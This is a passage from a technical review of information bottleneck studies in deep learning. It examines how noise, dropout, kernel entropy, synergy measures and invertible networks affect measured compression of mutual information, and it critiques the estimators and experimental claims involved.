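| LeNet5, then 50-50-10 | – | – | −0.26 (not significant) |
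| LeNet5 with varied widths | – | – | 0.49 |
| 50-10-10 | 0.38 | 0.77 | – |
| 1024-20-10-A-10 | 0.68 | 0.86 | – |
| 1024-20-10-A-10-20-10 | 0.78 | 0.60 | – |

On the SZT data, all four hidden layers had positive correlations, between 0.50 and 0.60. Nothnagel and Geiger conclude that the effect of compression depends on the task, the architecture and the regularization. In the table, architecture seems to matter most, because wherever they trained the same design on more than one image data set, the sign of the correlation stayed the same.

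Some of the positive values arise because a very narrow layer both forces compression and limits accuracy. In the networks with a layer of width A, the reported significance levels fit groups of 15 models, which would be five widths with three runs each and no weight decay. If so, the comparison is between wider and narrower bottlenecks. Two binary units produce only four patterns, so a network with A = 2 can give at most four different answers and get at most about 40% of the images right. These models must be the most compressed and the least accurate. Their low rank is weak evidence about whether discarding irrelevant detail is harmful, because they have also lost information about the label.

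Where weight decay varied instead, the relationship between I(X;T) and accuracy was often curved. In the small LeNet5 network on CIFAR-10, more weight decay steadily lowered I(X;T), while accuracy rose and then fell as the models went from overfitting to underfitting. The rank correlation over the whole range is weak, but it would be negative over the milder settings alone and positive over the stronger ones, so its sign can depend on which settings are included.

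The strongest negative correlation, −0.76, came from an MNIST network in which more weight decay raised the remaining information and lowered accuracy, so the least regularized models were both the most compressed and the most accurate. Nothnagel and Geiger call the rise in information surprising and leave it for future work. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, which Geiger also co-wrote, found that the relationship between information and clustering similarly changed sign between training set-ups. It proposes the still untested hypothesis that how well a model generalizes influences both quantities, rather than resulting from them.

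## Networks with noise added, which make mutual information finite

Binary units keep I(X;T) finite by limiting how many patterns a layer can produce. Adding random noise to the activations also keeps it finite, without any rounding. Two inputs with nearly equal activations then produce overlapping ranges of noisy values, so later layers cannot reliably distinguish them. I(X;T) depends on how far apart the inputs' activations are, so it can change during training even when no two inputs have identical activations before the noise is added. It also depends on the amount of noise, which the researcher usually chooses.

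### From distance to information

In the simplest version, every unit adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation β:

T = f(X) + Z,

where f(X) is the vector of activations before the noise Z. The information is

I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X),

where h is differential entropy, the counterpart of entropy for continuous variables. For a fixed input only the noise varies, so h(T|X) depends on β and the number of units but not on the weights. The weights matter through h(T), which grows as the activations for different inputs spread out. A standard result on noisy channels limits the information to ½ log₂(1 + 1/β²) bits per tanh unit, which is 3.3 bits for β = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for β = 0.01.

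Telling two equally likely inputs apart perfectly requires 1 bit of information. How much of this information remains after noise is added depends only on the distance between the inputs' activations, measured in units of β. The values below are calculated from the Gaussian formula and do not come from a paper.

| Distance between the activations | I(X;T), bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| β | 0.16 |
| 2β | 0.49 |
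| 4β | 0.91 |
| 6β | 0.99 |

The distance here is the straight-line distance across all units, so it grows with the width of the layer. Suppose two inputs differ by 0.05 in every unit, and β is 0.1. A single unit provides only 0.04 bits for telling them apart. With 144 such units, the distance is 0.6, or 6β, and the two inputs are almost perfectly distinguishable. Noise therefore makes the information in a wide layer finite, but its curve can still be flat. The ceiling is still log₂ N bits for a data set of N inputs, and the information in a wide noisy layer can be very close to it.

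### Four inputs and one noisy neuron

Goldfeld and colleagues illustrate compression with a single tanh neuron, T = tanh(wX + b) + Z, and four equally likely inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 to the other. The noise level is β = 0.01. Training starts at w = 0, where all four outputs coincide and the mutual information is zero. As w grows, the bias b stays near −2.3w, which puts the steep part of the tanh curve between 1 and 3.

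They plot the information over training. The table instead works it out for a few weights, using their bias.

| Weight w | Outputs for −3, −1, 1 and 3, before noise | I(X;T), bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.485, −0.319, −0.129, 0.070 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.990, −0.929, −0.572, 0.336 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | −0.999, −0.980, −0.721, 0.454 | 1.71 |
| 1 | −1.000, −0.997, −0.862, 0.604 | 1.51 |
| 3 | −1.000, −1.000, −0.999, 0.970 | 0.81 |

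A small weight is enough to separate all four inputs. As the weight grows, the outputs for −3 and −1 both approach −1, and once the gap between them is well below 0.01, the neuron has lost half a bit of information about the input. Later the output for 1 also approaches −1, and the information drops again. In the paper's training run, these two drops came at around epochs 1,000 and 10,000. The label has 0.81 bits of entropy, because one input in four belongs to the second class, so the neuron ends up with only the label information. Without noise, I(X;T) would be 2 bits at every weight except zero.

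With much more noise, the three inputs of the first class are indistinguishable at every weight, so the information only rises as the two classes move apart. The same neuron therefore shows compression at one noise level and none at another, although its noise-free outputs cluster in both cases.

### Noise in the network and noise in the measurement

Goldfeld and colleagues made the noise part of the network's operation. Every hidden layer adds noise and passes the noisy values on, so the data processing inequality holds, and the weights adapt to the noise during training. They wanted the noise to be equally strong in all directions, so that it would be comparable to binning, and weak enough for the networks to resemble ordinary ones.

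They tested the last requirement on MNIST with noisy versions of their convolutional network, whose noise-free version had stayed at the ceiling even with two bins per unit. Of 10,000 validation images, the network misclassified an average of 50 when trained without noise or dropout, 50 with β = 0.05, 51 with β = 0.1, 86 with β = 0.2 and 2,200 with β = 0.5. For small β, the activations also remained similar to those of the noise-free network, though less so in the inner layers. The noise was switched off for testing, so these counts show that training with a little noise barely increases errors. They don't show how well the network classifies with the noise on, which is the condition for which I(X;T) is defined.

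Other studies train an ordinary network and add noise only to compute the information, as Saxe and colleagues did for their ReLU networks. Geiger points out that the standard deviation of this noise acts much like a bin width. Like a binned value, the result describes distances between activations in the layer at a scale that is set by the measurement and plays no part in the network's computation.

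Multiplying the weights and biases of a ReLU layer by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the function computed by an ordinary network unchanged. But the layer's activations are now ten times further apart, so information measured with a fixed amount of added noise goes up. In a network with built-in noise, the same change makes the noise smaller relative to the activations, so the next layer actually receives more information.

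ReLU activations have no upper bound, and in networks with built-in noise, some of them seem to keep spreading out during training. Goldfeld and colleagues found almost no compression in these networks on the SZT data. Many activations gathered at zero, which lowers the information, but others kept moving further out along the positive axis, which raises it. The two effects roughly cancelled, so the curve was nearly flat. Quantized networks have flat curves for a different reason, which is that different inputs keep producing different activation patterns.

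### Compression in the noisy SZT network

In a tanh network with β = 0.005, compression did occur. The information in the three-unit last hidden layer rose until epoch 28. Around epoch 80 the activations began to cluster and the information fell. It fell further as saturation pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube formed by the units' ranges. With β = 0.01 the clusters still formed, but compression was very mild because the stronger noise had blurred neighbouring inputs together before the clusters tightened.

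Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the tanh network with a penalty that keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal, so that they roughly preserve lengths and angles. This kept most units from saturating. No tight clusters formed, and compression disappeared apart from small early fluctuations. Compression can also occur without saturation. A network with purely linear layers lost information as it projected the inputs into fewer dimensions and grouped them.

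The penalized network also generalized slightly better, with 98% test accuracy against 97%. Its test loss did not rise, whereas the unpenalized network's test loss rose from about epoch 3,200, while two of its layers were compressing. Goldfeld and colleagues take this to suggest that compression may not cause good generalization. One pair of networks can't settle the question, since the penalty changes more than the amount of compression, but the result agrees with the earlier counterexamples from Saxe and colleagues.

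### What an accurate estimate costs

The information in a noisy network has no simple formula, so Goldfeld and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run the inputs through the noisy network up to the layer, and record each activation vector just before the layer adds its own noise.
2. Place a Gaussian with standard deviation β on each recorded vector. The entropy of this mixture estimates h(T).
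3. Run a single input through the network many times with fresh noise, and compute the entropy of the resulting mixture in the same way. The average over all inputs estimates h(T|X).
4. Subtract the second estimate from the first.

A single point on a curve for n inputs requires n + 1 of these entropies, and each needs numerical integration. With n inputs and n repetitions for each, the average error for a layer of d tanh units is at most

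(8cᵈ + d ln(1 + 1/β²)) / (4√n) nats,

where c is a constant. The error shrinks with the square root of n but grows exponentially with the width of the layer. A cleverer method cannot avoid this, because Goldfeld and colleagues show that any good estimator needs exponentially many samples in the worst case. For β around 0.1, their own estimator needs at least about 2^(0.99d) samples to avoid a noticeable bias on the hardest distributions. That is about 900 samples for ten units and more than 10³⁸ for the 128-unit layer of the MNIST network.

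Even for the SZT network, the theory requires an impractical 4 × 10⁹ samples to guarantee an error of at most about 0.8 nats, or 1.2 bits. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 × 10⁶, having found that more samples did not change the result. With a thousandth as many samples, the same bound allows an error about 32 times larger, or some 36 bits, which is three times the maximum possible value for this data set. The published curves therefore rely on the finding that the estimates were stable, not on the theorem. Checking for stability is sensible, but an estimate whose bias shrinks very slowly would also look stable, and Goldfeld and colleagues note that no empirical test for the bias exists. The curves are more believable because they rise and fall with the visible spreading and clustering of the activations.

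### Reducing the dimensions first

The bound is pessimistic because it covers activations that fill all d dimensions in complicated ways, whereas real activations may vary mainly along a few directions. Greenewald, Kingsbury and Yu (2023), in *High-Dimensional Smoothed Entropy Estimation via Dimensionality Reduction*, used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, and kept only the first few before estimating the entropy. The exponential part of the error then depends on the number of directions kept instead of d. Dropping the other directions adds an error that depends on the variance discarded and does not shrink with more samples.

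On the SZT network, three or five directions were enough to reproduce the trends found without PCA. Greenewald and colleagues then measured a noisy convolutional network on 10,000 MNIST images. The estimates were clearly below the ceiling of 13.3 bits, especially in the deeper layers, and fell from layer to layer as the data processing inequality requires. But they hardly changed from epoch to epoch, and the researchers left explaining this to future work.

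This is an important case for understanding flat curves, because log₂ N can't be what kept these ones level. It doesn't follow that the full layers were below the ceiling, though, since projecting activations onto a few directions can only remove information. Butakov and colleagues derive a limit on the loss. If PCA keeps d of D directions, and the largest discarded variance is λ, the loss is at most

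((D − d)/2) · log₂(1 + λ/β²) bits.

For a layer of 128 units reduced to five, this limit is about 62 bits when λ equals the noise variance. It falls below 1 bit only when λ is less than about 1.1% of the noise variance. Directions that seem negligible beside the main ones can therefore matter a great deal when the noise is weak.

### What Butakov and colleagues assumed and found

Butakov and colleagues compress the input as well as the layers. Their method relies on the manifold hypothesis, the assumption that high-dimensional data lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension. For example, a photograph of a rigid object from an unknown position may have a million pixels but only a few degrees of freedom. If the compression is smooth and gives each point on the surface its own code, the mutual information does not change, so they can estimate it from the short codes.

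Otherwise the method has no general guarantee. Suppose a layer produces two independent numbers, one that varies widely but has nothing to do with the input, and one that varies little but carries all the information about the input. PCA with one direction keeps the first number, because that minimizes reconstruction error, and discards all the information about the input. Butakov and colleagues prove that this loss can be arbitrarily large.

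Tests of the method used artificial images of rectangles and blurred spots, for which the true mutual information was known. On the raw pixels of 8-by-8 images of spots, two standard estimators that use distances to nearest neighbours had typical errors of about 12 bits. After PCA, the error of one of them was 1.9 bits. Reducing the images with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reconstruct its input from a short code, also gave good estimates on larger images. But these images have exactly two or four degrees of freedom, so they satisfy the assumption by design.

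Butakov and colleagues reduced each MNIST image of a handwritten digit to four numbers with an autoencoder, although they cite an estimate that these images have 12 or 13 dimensions. They also reduced each layer's activations to four numbers, using PCA. Their network had three convolutional layers with 8, 16 and 32 filters, a fully connected layer of 32 units, and an output layer of ten units. They added noise by multiplying each activation by a random number close to 1, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.001, and took measurements over 300 epochs of training.

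Butakov and colleagues found no clear, large-scale compression phase. The number of fitting and compression phases seemed to vary from layer to layer. The first switch from fitting to compression coincided with a faster fall in the training loss. They suggest that the phases may reflect different regimes of learning, but they want more evidence before concluding this.

The movement is notable because exact measurements of convolutional networks had shown almost none outside the output layer. But the curves describe summaries that reduce each image and each layer's output to four numbers. If training shifts information between a layer's four widest directions and the remaining ones, the measured value changes even when the layer's total information does not. The original two-phase hypothesis is about the total, so this experiment neither confirms nor refutes it.

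### Dropout as a source of noise

Few practical networks add Gaussian noise to every layer, but many use dropout during training. Dropout multiplies the activations by random numbers, and if these vary continuously, I(X;T) is finite. Multiplicative noise grows with the activations, so if every activation doubles, the noise doubles too and the information stays the same. This is useful for measurement because a ReLU layer can't raise its information just by making its activations larger, as it can with additive noise.

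The proof has to deal with activations near zero, where the noise almost vanishes. On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition:

log |T| = log |f(X)| + log |D|,

where D is the random factor for one unit. The noise then has a fixed size, but log |f(X)| runs to minus infinity as the activation approaches zero. A layer could in principle store unlimited information in how close to zero its activations are. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* rules this out for ReLU networks by showing that the average of log |f(X)|, taken over inputs with a non-zero activation, is finite when the inputs have a bounded density on a bounded region.

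The theorem in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* covers analytic activation functions, which have a convergent power series around every point. These include tanh, the sigmoid and GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. The proof uses the fact that, at a small distance r from the nearest zero of such a function f, |f| is at least a positive constant times a power of r. Its logarithm therefore falls no faster than a multiple of log r, whose integral is finite even down to r = 0. The theorem also requires the random factors of different units to be independent once the input is fixed, with limits on their variance and entropy.

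In a LeNet, the 2023 dropout paper found clear compression when it measured the information left after dropout noise. Binning the activations of the same layer did not show this compression. The paper presents its result as a strong indication of a compression phase, though not conclusive evidence for the information bottleneck hypothesis. Butakov and colleagues object that the entropy estimator used for the Gaussian-dropout results needs exponentially many samples in wide layers. The contrast with binning is still informative, because the true value for that noisy layer is finite, and the two methods for estimating it gave different trends.

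### Low information without tight clusters

Finite mutual information allows a direct test of whether low mutual information occurs together with tight clusters. The roughly 500 models in *Geometric and Information Compression*, described earlier, come from two experiments that handle noise differently.

Four set-ups used the conditional entropy bottleneck, a training objective that adds

I(X;T|Y) + (accuracy weight) × (classification loss).

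I(X;T|Y) is the information about the input that remains once the label is known. For each input, the network computes an average activation vector and how much noise to add, so training sets the noise level. The researchers varied the accuracy weight between 2 and 1,000. A fully connected network and LeNet5 classified FashionMNIST, and two larger convolutional networks classified CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The objective already contains an upper bound on the information, so the researchers didn't need a separate estimator.

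The other four set-ups, three convolutional networks for images and a small language model called MiniBERT for news articles, each used Gaussian dropout with a fixed variance. Here the researchers changed how tightly the classes clustered by rewarding or penalizing tightness during training. To estimate the information, they fitted one probability model to all activations together and another that predicts the activations from the input, then subtracted the second model's average uncertainty from the first's. Each model can only overstate the true entropy, so the errors partly cancel. The researchers argue that the second model has the larger error because its task is harder, which would make the estimate too low, but they expect this rather than prove it.

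A simple formula shows why low information need not mean tight clusters. Suppose that the points of a class are spread around its centre in two dimensions with variance s² in each, and that the network adds noise with variance β². Then

I(X;T|Y) = log₂(1 + s²/β²) bits.

| Spread of the class, s² | Noise, β² | Information beyond the label, bits | Total variance per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
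| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 6.7 | 0.0101 |

The top two rows have the same information, although the second class has a hundred times the variance. The bottom row has the tightest cluster and the most information. The information depends only on the ratio of spread to noise, while the tightness of a noisy cluster depends on their sum.

This accounts for the conditional entropy bottleneck models. When the objective put less weight on accuracy, they added more noise, which both lowered the information and loosened the clusters. It also explains why Goldfeld and colleagues saw clustering and compression occur together, since they kept the noise fixed while the clusters tightened. It explains the dropout models less well. Their noise variance was also fixed, so by the formula, tighter clusters should have had less information, but on the whole they had more. One possible reason, besides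 the untested hypothesis about generalization mentioned earlier, is that multiplicative noise, whose absolute size changes with the activations, behaves differently from the noise in the formula.

Among the bottleneck models, those with more information about the input tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.74 on test data. This is weak evidence against compression itself, because some of the models with the least information were underfitted and had too much noise to classify well. In the dropout experiments, accuracy had almost no relationship with either quantity.

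### Infinitely wide networks with random starting weights

The noise can also come from differences between networks in an ensemble. *Information in Infinite Ensembles of Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi, 2019) studies infinitely many networks of infinite width that start from different random weights and train on the same data. In this limit, each network's output depends linearly on its weights throughout training. For a given input, the outputs across the ensemble follow a Gaussian distribution, with explicit formulas for its mean and spread at any moment of training.

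That spread plays the role of β. I(X;T) now measures how much information an output gives about the input when the network that produced it is unknown. If the network's weights were known, it would be an ordinary noise-free function, and the information could be infinite. T is also the output here, so the result does not apply to the flat curves of hidden layers.

Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi trained such ensembles on artificial Gaussian data with 30 input numbers and one target, for which the best trade-off between the two kinds of information is known. The information about the input stayed finite and quite small however long training lasted. They estimated it from batches of 1,000 inputs, so the estimate could not exceed 10 bits. Many of the ensembles came close to the best trade-off when training was stopped at the right moment.

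In his review, Geiger lists this study among those that observed no compression. He must mean no compression phase, a fall in information during training, because Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi write that the ensemble "compresses the input quite strongly". Averaging over the unknown starting weights discards most of the information at every stage, so the ensemble can compress strongly even if the information doesn't decline later.

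The variance of the initial weights controlled how much information the ensemble extracted, just as the noise level does in a single network. On the Gaussian data, ensembles with the largest variance underfitted, and those with smaller variances overfitted late in training. Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi also trained convolutional ensembles to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. With an S-shaped activation function similar to tanh, the ensembles that held more information about the input overfitted. With ReLU, the ensembles that held more information did not overfit, so even in this simplified setting a high I(X;T) was not a reliable sign of poor generalization.

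## VGG16 and other networks measured with kernel entropy and synergy

Two groups tried to get curves that change during training from large networks by plotting a different quantity instead of adding noise. In *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy* (2019), Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues computed an entropy from the similarities between inputs and applied it to VGG16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers. In 2025, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi proposed a measure of how a network's output depends on single features of the input. Both groups reported compression in ReLU networks, but a fall in either quantity does not mean that I(X;T), the Shannon information in the original theory, has fallen.

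### Entropy from similarities

Matrix-based Rényi entropy, or kernel entropy for short, starts by comparing every pair of activation vectors with a Gaussian kernel:

k(i,j) = exp(−‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖² / σ²).

The similarity k is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. The kernel width σ sets the scale. For N inputs, dividing the N-by-N table of similarities by N gives a matrix A whose eigenvalues λᵢ are never negative and add up to 1, like probabilities. The entropy of order α is

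S_α(A) = log₂(Σ λᵢ^α) / (1 − α).

Earlier work set α to 1.01. Wickstrøm and colleagues let α approach 1, which gives −Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ, Shannon's formula applied to the eigenvalues. The entropy ranges from zero, when all inputs coincide, to log₂ N bits, when no two inputs are similar and every eigenvalue is 1/N.

Suppose a layer places inputs a and b at distance 1 from each other and c at distance 10 from both. The values below are original calculations.

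| Kernel width σ | Similarity of a and b | Similarity of c to a or b | Kernel entropy, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The layer keeps all three inputs distinct, so the exact I(X;T) is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, in every row. Only the kernel width affects whether their activations count as different in the kernel entropy.

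For mutual information, one multiplies the similarity tables of two variables entry by entry, so that a pair counts as similar only if it is similar in both. After rescaling, this gives a joint entropy, and

I(X;T) = S(A_X) + S(A_T) − S(A_X, A_T).

If the input kernel treats all inputs as different, the joint entropy equals S(A_X), so I(X;T) reduces to the layer's kernel entropy, just as it equals H(T) in the exact case.

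### A width chosen with the help of the labels

Wickstrøm and colleagues chose a separate kernel width for each layer, between 0.1 and 10 times the mean distance between the layer's activations. They picked the width that produced similarities closest to an ideal table, with 1 for pairs in the same class and 0 for all other pairs. In the example, if a and b share a class, the best width is about 4.7. The kernel entropy is then 1.02 bits, close to the label's entropy of 0.92 bits.

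This rule makes the measurement as sensitive as possible to class structure. It also removes the effect of overall scale. If all activations double, the best width doubles and the entropy stays the same. A falling curve can therefore come from clustering but not from a change in scale, which could also lower the curve if the bins or noise were fixed. Geiger points out that when images of the same class lie close together and the classes lie far apart, the matrix has roughly as many large eigenvalues as there are classes. With ten equally sized classes, the kernel entropy then approaches 3.3 bits, even if every image still has distinct activations.

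### What the VGG16 curves showed

The measurements used batches of 100 images, so no value could exceed log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Wickstrøm and colleagues averaged the curves over neighbouring batches to reduce noise.

| Network and data | Hidden layers | Output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 1024-20-20-20, MNIST training images | Fitting, then compression, with both ReLU and tanh | I(T;Y) settles near 3.3 bits |
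| Three convolutional layers and 256 units, MNIST training images | Little movement, no clear fitting | Similar to the fully connected network |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 training images | Fitting, then compression in several layers | Higher final I(T;Y) than on test images |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 test images | Fitting, no visible compression | Fitting and compression |

The fully connected network had the same layer widths as the ReLU network in which Saxe and colleagues found no compression, but it added batch normalization. The small convolutional network stayed almost flat even under the new measure. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest that its layers extract the necessary information within a few iterations.

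The VGG16 results are averages over only two runs. The network classified nearly all training images correctly but only about 90% of test images. Its hidden layers probably drew the training images into tighter clusters than the test images, which would explain why compression appeared mainly on the training data.

The estimates also broke the data processing inequality once, in VGG16. On average, the estimated information about the input fell from each layer to the next in the fully connected network, and at every step but one in VGG16. Kernel entropy can rise where the true information can't, because a layer may move similar inputs apart without separating any that earlier layers had merged. Geiger found another impossible result in the plots for the convolutional networks, where the estimate of I(T;Y) exceeded that of I(X;T) at the softmax output. Geiger explains that the two estimates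 were not comparable, as Wickstrøm and colleagues had used a kernel width of 8 for the inputs and 0.1 for the labels.

Wickstrøm and colleagues studied early stopping on the fully connected MNIST network, not on VGG16. Early stopping ends training when validation accuracy has not improved for a set number of iterations. With a limit of five iterations, training would have ended before several layers compressed, and they suggested that compression might be linked to overfitting. *Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Tensor Kernels and Matrix-Based Entropy* (Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues, 2023), the later journal version, cautions that test error in some large networks falls, rises and then falls again, so longer training can help. The order of events in one small network is weak evidence for or against a link between compression and overfitting.

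### Why the estimate left the ceiling

In 2018, Cheng and colleagues argued that in wide layers I(X;T) stays near H(X) and I(T;Y) stays near H(Y), and they therefore measured only the output. Wickstrøm and colleagues replied that this depends on the estimator and does not hold for theirs. Their curves are not flat, but the curves plot a quantity other than mutual information, so they don't refute Cheng and colleagues' claim.

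The movement depends on how kernel entropy combines channels. An earlier version computed one similarity table per channel and multiplied them all. If two images have a similarity of 0.99 in each of 512 channels, the product is 0.006. Nearly all images then look unrelated, and the values return to their ceiling. *Convergence Behavior of DNNs with Mutual-Information-Based Regularization* reports that the earlier version's estimates also violated the data processing inequality on VGG16.

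Wickstrøm and colleagues replaced the product with a single kernel over the whole layer. They proved that the two methods agree if all channels share the same width, so the new kernel by itself does not prevent saturation. The curves dropped below their maximum because the width could grow with the distances in the layer. With a width fixed well below those distances, every image in a batch would again count as different, and the values would return to 6.6 bits for the input and about 3.3 for the label.

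Wickstrøm and colleagues also cite a bound on how far a kernel quantity computed from a sample can lie from its value for the whole population. The bound does not contain the number of dimensions, which makes the kernel quantity easier to estimate in wide layers but does not turn it into Shannon information. In the 2023 version, they compared the two on 100-dimensional Gaussian data. The estimates correlated with the exact values at about 0.99, but the numbers had to differ, because with unit variance the exact differential entropy is 205 bits, while kernel entropy from 500 samples can't exceed 9 bits. The comparison set kernel widths from the median distance between samples instead of from labels, so it did not test the rule used for the networks.

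The rule used to set the kernel width can matter a great deal. Geiger reports that Yu and colleagues found no compression when they applied kernel entropy to a LeNet5 with sigmoid units, using a standard rule of thumb for the width. Among later papers, *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) derives the width from each image's ten nearest neighbours, while *The Generalization Ridge* (2025) fixes it at 1 for language models and treats low entropy as a sign of "redundancy or compression". *LLaVAFlow* (2026) applies the measure to models that combine images and text, and *High-Order Triadic Functional Connectivity in the Brain and Beyond* (2026) applies it to brain connectivity. Kernel entropy is useful in such work for summarising how varied a set of representations is, but values obtained with different widths are not comparable.

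### Synergy and interaction information

Synergy is information that several variables provide together but not separately. The standard example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. If the bits are random, neither bit alone gives any information about the result, but together they determine it.

A complete breakdown into synergistic, redundant and unique information quickly becomes unmanageable. For nine features it would have about 5 × 10²² terms. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi instead use interaction information. For feature Xᵢ, this is the information from all features together, minus what Xᵢ gives alone and what the others give without it. Averaged over N features, it is

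Syn = I(X;Y) − (1/N) Σ [I(X₋ᵢ;Y) + I(Xᵢ;Y)],

where X₋ᵢ means all features except Xᵢ. Some two-feature cases, worked out here, show how it behaves:

| What the label contains | Both features, bits | Each feature alone, bits | Syn, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two random bits | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two independent bits, one per feature | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One bit that both features contain | 1 | 1 | −1 |
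| One XOR bit and one bit that both contain | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last row has one bit of synergy and one bit of redundancy, which cancel. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) points out that O-information, another single-number summary, also gives only the net balance of synergy and redundancy.

### The generalized objective

Westphal and colleagues propose that learning should maximise

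I(Z;Y) − (1/(2βN)) Σ [I(X₋ᵢ;Q) + I(Xᵢ;Q)].

Here Z is the network's output. Q is a variable built from pairs of outputs and labels, with more weight on pairs that occur more often than they would by chance. The sum, called the complexity term, penalises outputs that can be predicted from one feature or from all features but one. The formula includes no hidden layer, so a training run has one curve instead of one per layer. That curve can't show whether hidden layers keep or lose information.

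Suppose a network learning XOR first outputs a copy of one input bit and later outputs the correct XOR. With Z in place of Q, the complexity term without the factor 1/β falls from 0.5 bits to zero. But the output carries 1 bit of information about the input at both times, and a hidden layer can hold both input bits throughout. The new measure therefore shows compression even though no layer has lost Shannon information.

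Westphal and colleagues prove that, for a network with perfect training accuracy, the new objective is at least as large as the original one. The proof uses the fact that no set of features can give more information about the output than the output's entropy, which is at most I(X;T). They conclude that optimising the old objective also optimises the new one, but raising a lower bound does not necessarily raise the quantity it bounds. The theorem also assumes that Q, Z and Y are identical, in which case the complexity term depends only on the data. Every network that fits the training labels perfectly then has the same score, regardless of what its hidden layers compute.

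They favour synergy because, for the same total information, a more synergistic function has a smaller sum of the information it shares with the input alone and with the noise alone. They argue that less information about the noise means a smoother function and better generalization. The XOR of a signal bit and a random noise bit is a counterexample, because it has no mutual information with the noise alone, yet flipping the noise bit always flips the output.

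They also report that, across ResNets of 20 to 110 layers (networks whose blocks add their input to their output), a measure of interaction between images and random cropping or flipping had a correlation of −0.79 with the gap between training and test performance. The measure concerns noise in the training images, so this correlation supports the complexity term only indirectly.

### ReLU networks, ResNets and BERT

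Westphal and colleagues repeated the small-network experiments with tanh, ReLU and three other activation functions. With binned estimates, the original measure showed compression only for tanh, while the new complexity term fell for all five. The plots rescale both axes to run from 0 to 1, so a fall of 0.01 bits could look as large as one of several bits. They therefore show the direction of change, but not whether the complexity term's curve would be nearly flat if plotted in bits.

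The term also fell in ResNets of 20, 56, 80 and 110 layers trained on CIFAR-10. The smallest network mostly gained label information while complexity declined, and the larger ones began to show separate phases. Calculating the term for all 3,072 input values would have taken a lot of computation, so the researchers reduced each image to 50 numbers and sorted each number into one of 30 bins.

This probably brings the ceiling back in the estimate of I(X₋ᵢ;Q). With one of the 50 numbers removed, the other 49 are more than enough to give each of the 5,000 measured images its own binned pattern. The estimate then equals the entropy of Q, whatever the network has learned. Half of the complexity term would follow the variety of the outputs, so its fall could reflect the growing confidence that already compresses ordinary output layers. The paper does not report this result, which is deduced here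 from its procedure.

The same problem probably affects the experiment with BERT, a 12-layer language model that the researchers trained further to sort news articles into four topics. The features were 128 token IDs, which are the positions of words or word pieces in BERT's vocabulary list. These were again divided into 30 bins, so each bin grouped tokens by position, not by meaning. The curves varied widely between runs. When the researchers first trained the model on random labels for three epochs, training on the correct labels then gave more regular curves for both the old and the new measure, so the improvement was not specific to synergy.

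Other estimators gave mixed results. Kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each data point, confirmed the compression in the small networks. It also confirmed it in BERT, where both measures compressed after the random-label stage, but neither measure gave an interpretable pattern for the ResNets. An estimator based on a Gaussian approximation often showed compression under both measures in the small networks, sometimes followed by a renewed rise in the new measure, but gave no interpretable pattern for ResNets or BERT. Westphal and colleagues describe these checks as strong support for their theory, but the compression in ResNets appeared only with binning.

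## ImageNet networks: invertible models and tests of what a decoder recovers

Kernel entropy and synergy measurements vary even for large networks, but they can't show whether a network has to lose information about its input to classify well. In *i-RevNet*, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) tested this directly by building a network whose hidden layers cannot lose any information about the input. They trained it on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and matched the accuracy of a standard network. Other researchers have since studied what ordinary ImageNet networks keep by fitting decoders to rebuild all or part of an image from a layer's activations.

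### How i-RevNet undoes each layer

Each i-RevNet block splits its input into two halves, u and v, and computes two new halves:

u′ = v, and v′ = u + F(v).

F is a stack of three convolutions, each preceded by batch normalization and ReLU. The inverse of the block is v = u′ and u = v′ − F(u′). Both the block and its inverse run F in the forward direction, so F needs no inverse and can map different inputs to the same output. If F squared its argument, for example, the block would map (0, −3) to (−3, 9) and (0, 3) to (3, 9). The squares are equal, but the outputs differ because the block also passes on the number it squared.

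Pooling would break this scheme, so Jacobsen and colleagues replaced it with a reshuffle that moves the four values in each 2-by-2 block of positions into four channels. This leaves a quarter as many positions and four times as many channels.

The network loses information only after the last block, where it averages each channel over all positions, applies ReLU, and projects the result onto 1,000 class scores. In the smaller version, every hidden layer holds 150,528 numbers, as many as the input image, and the averaging reduces them to 3,072. Even this step might not change an exact count, because two photographs would collide only if all their remaining numbers matched. I(X;T) on the training set would probably stay at its ceiling of 20.3 bits at least until the class scores.

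| Network | Can hidden layers lose information? | Parameters, millions | ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | Yes | 26 | 24.7% |
| RevNet, 56 layers | Yes, where it pools or down-samples | 28 | 25.2% |
| i-RevNet, 56 layers, input padded with zeros | No | 181 | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet, 300 layers, no padding | No | 29 | 26.7% |

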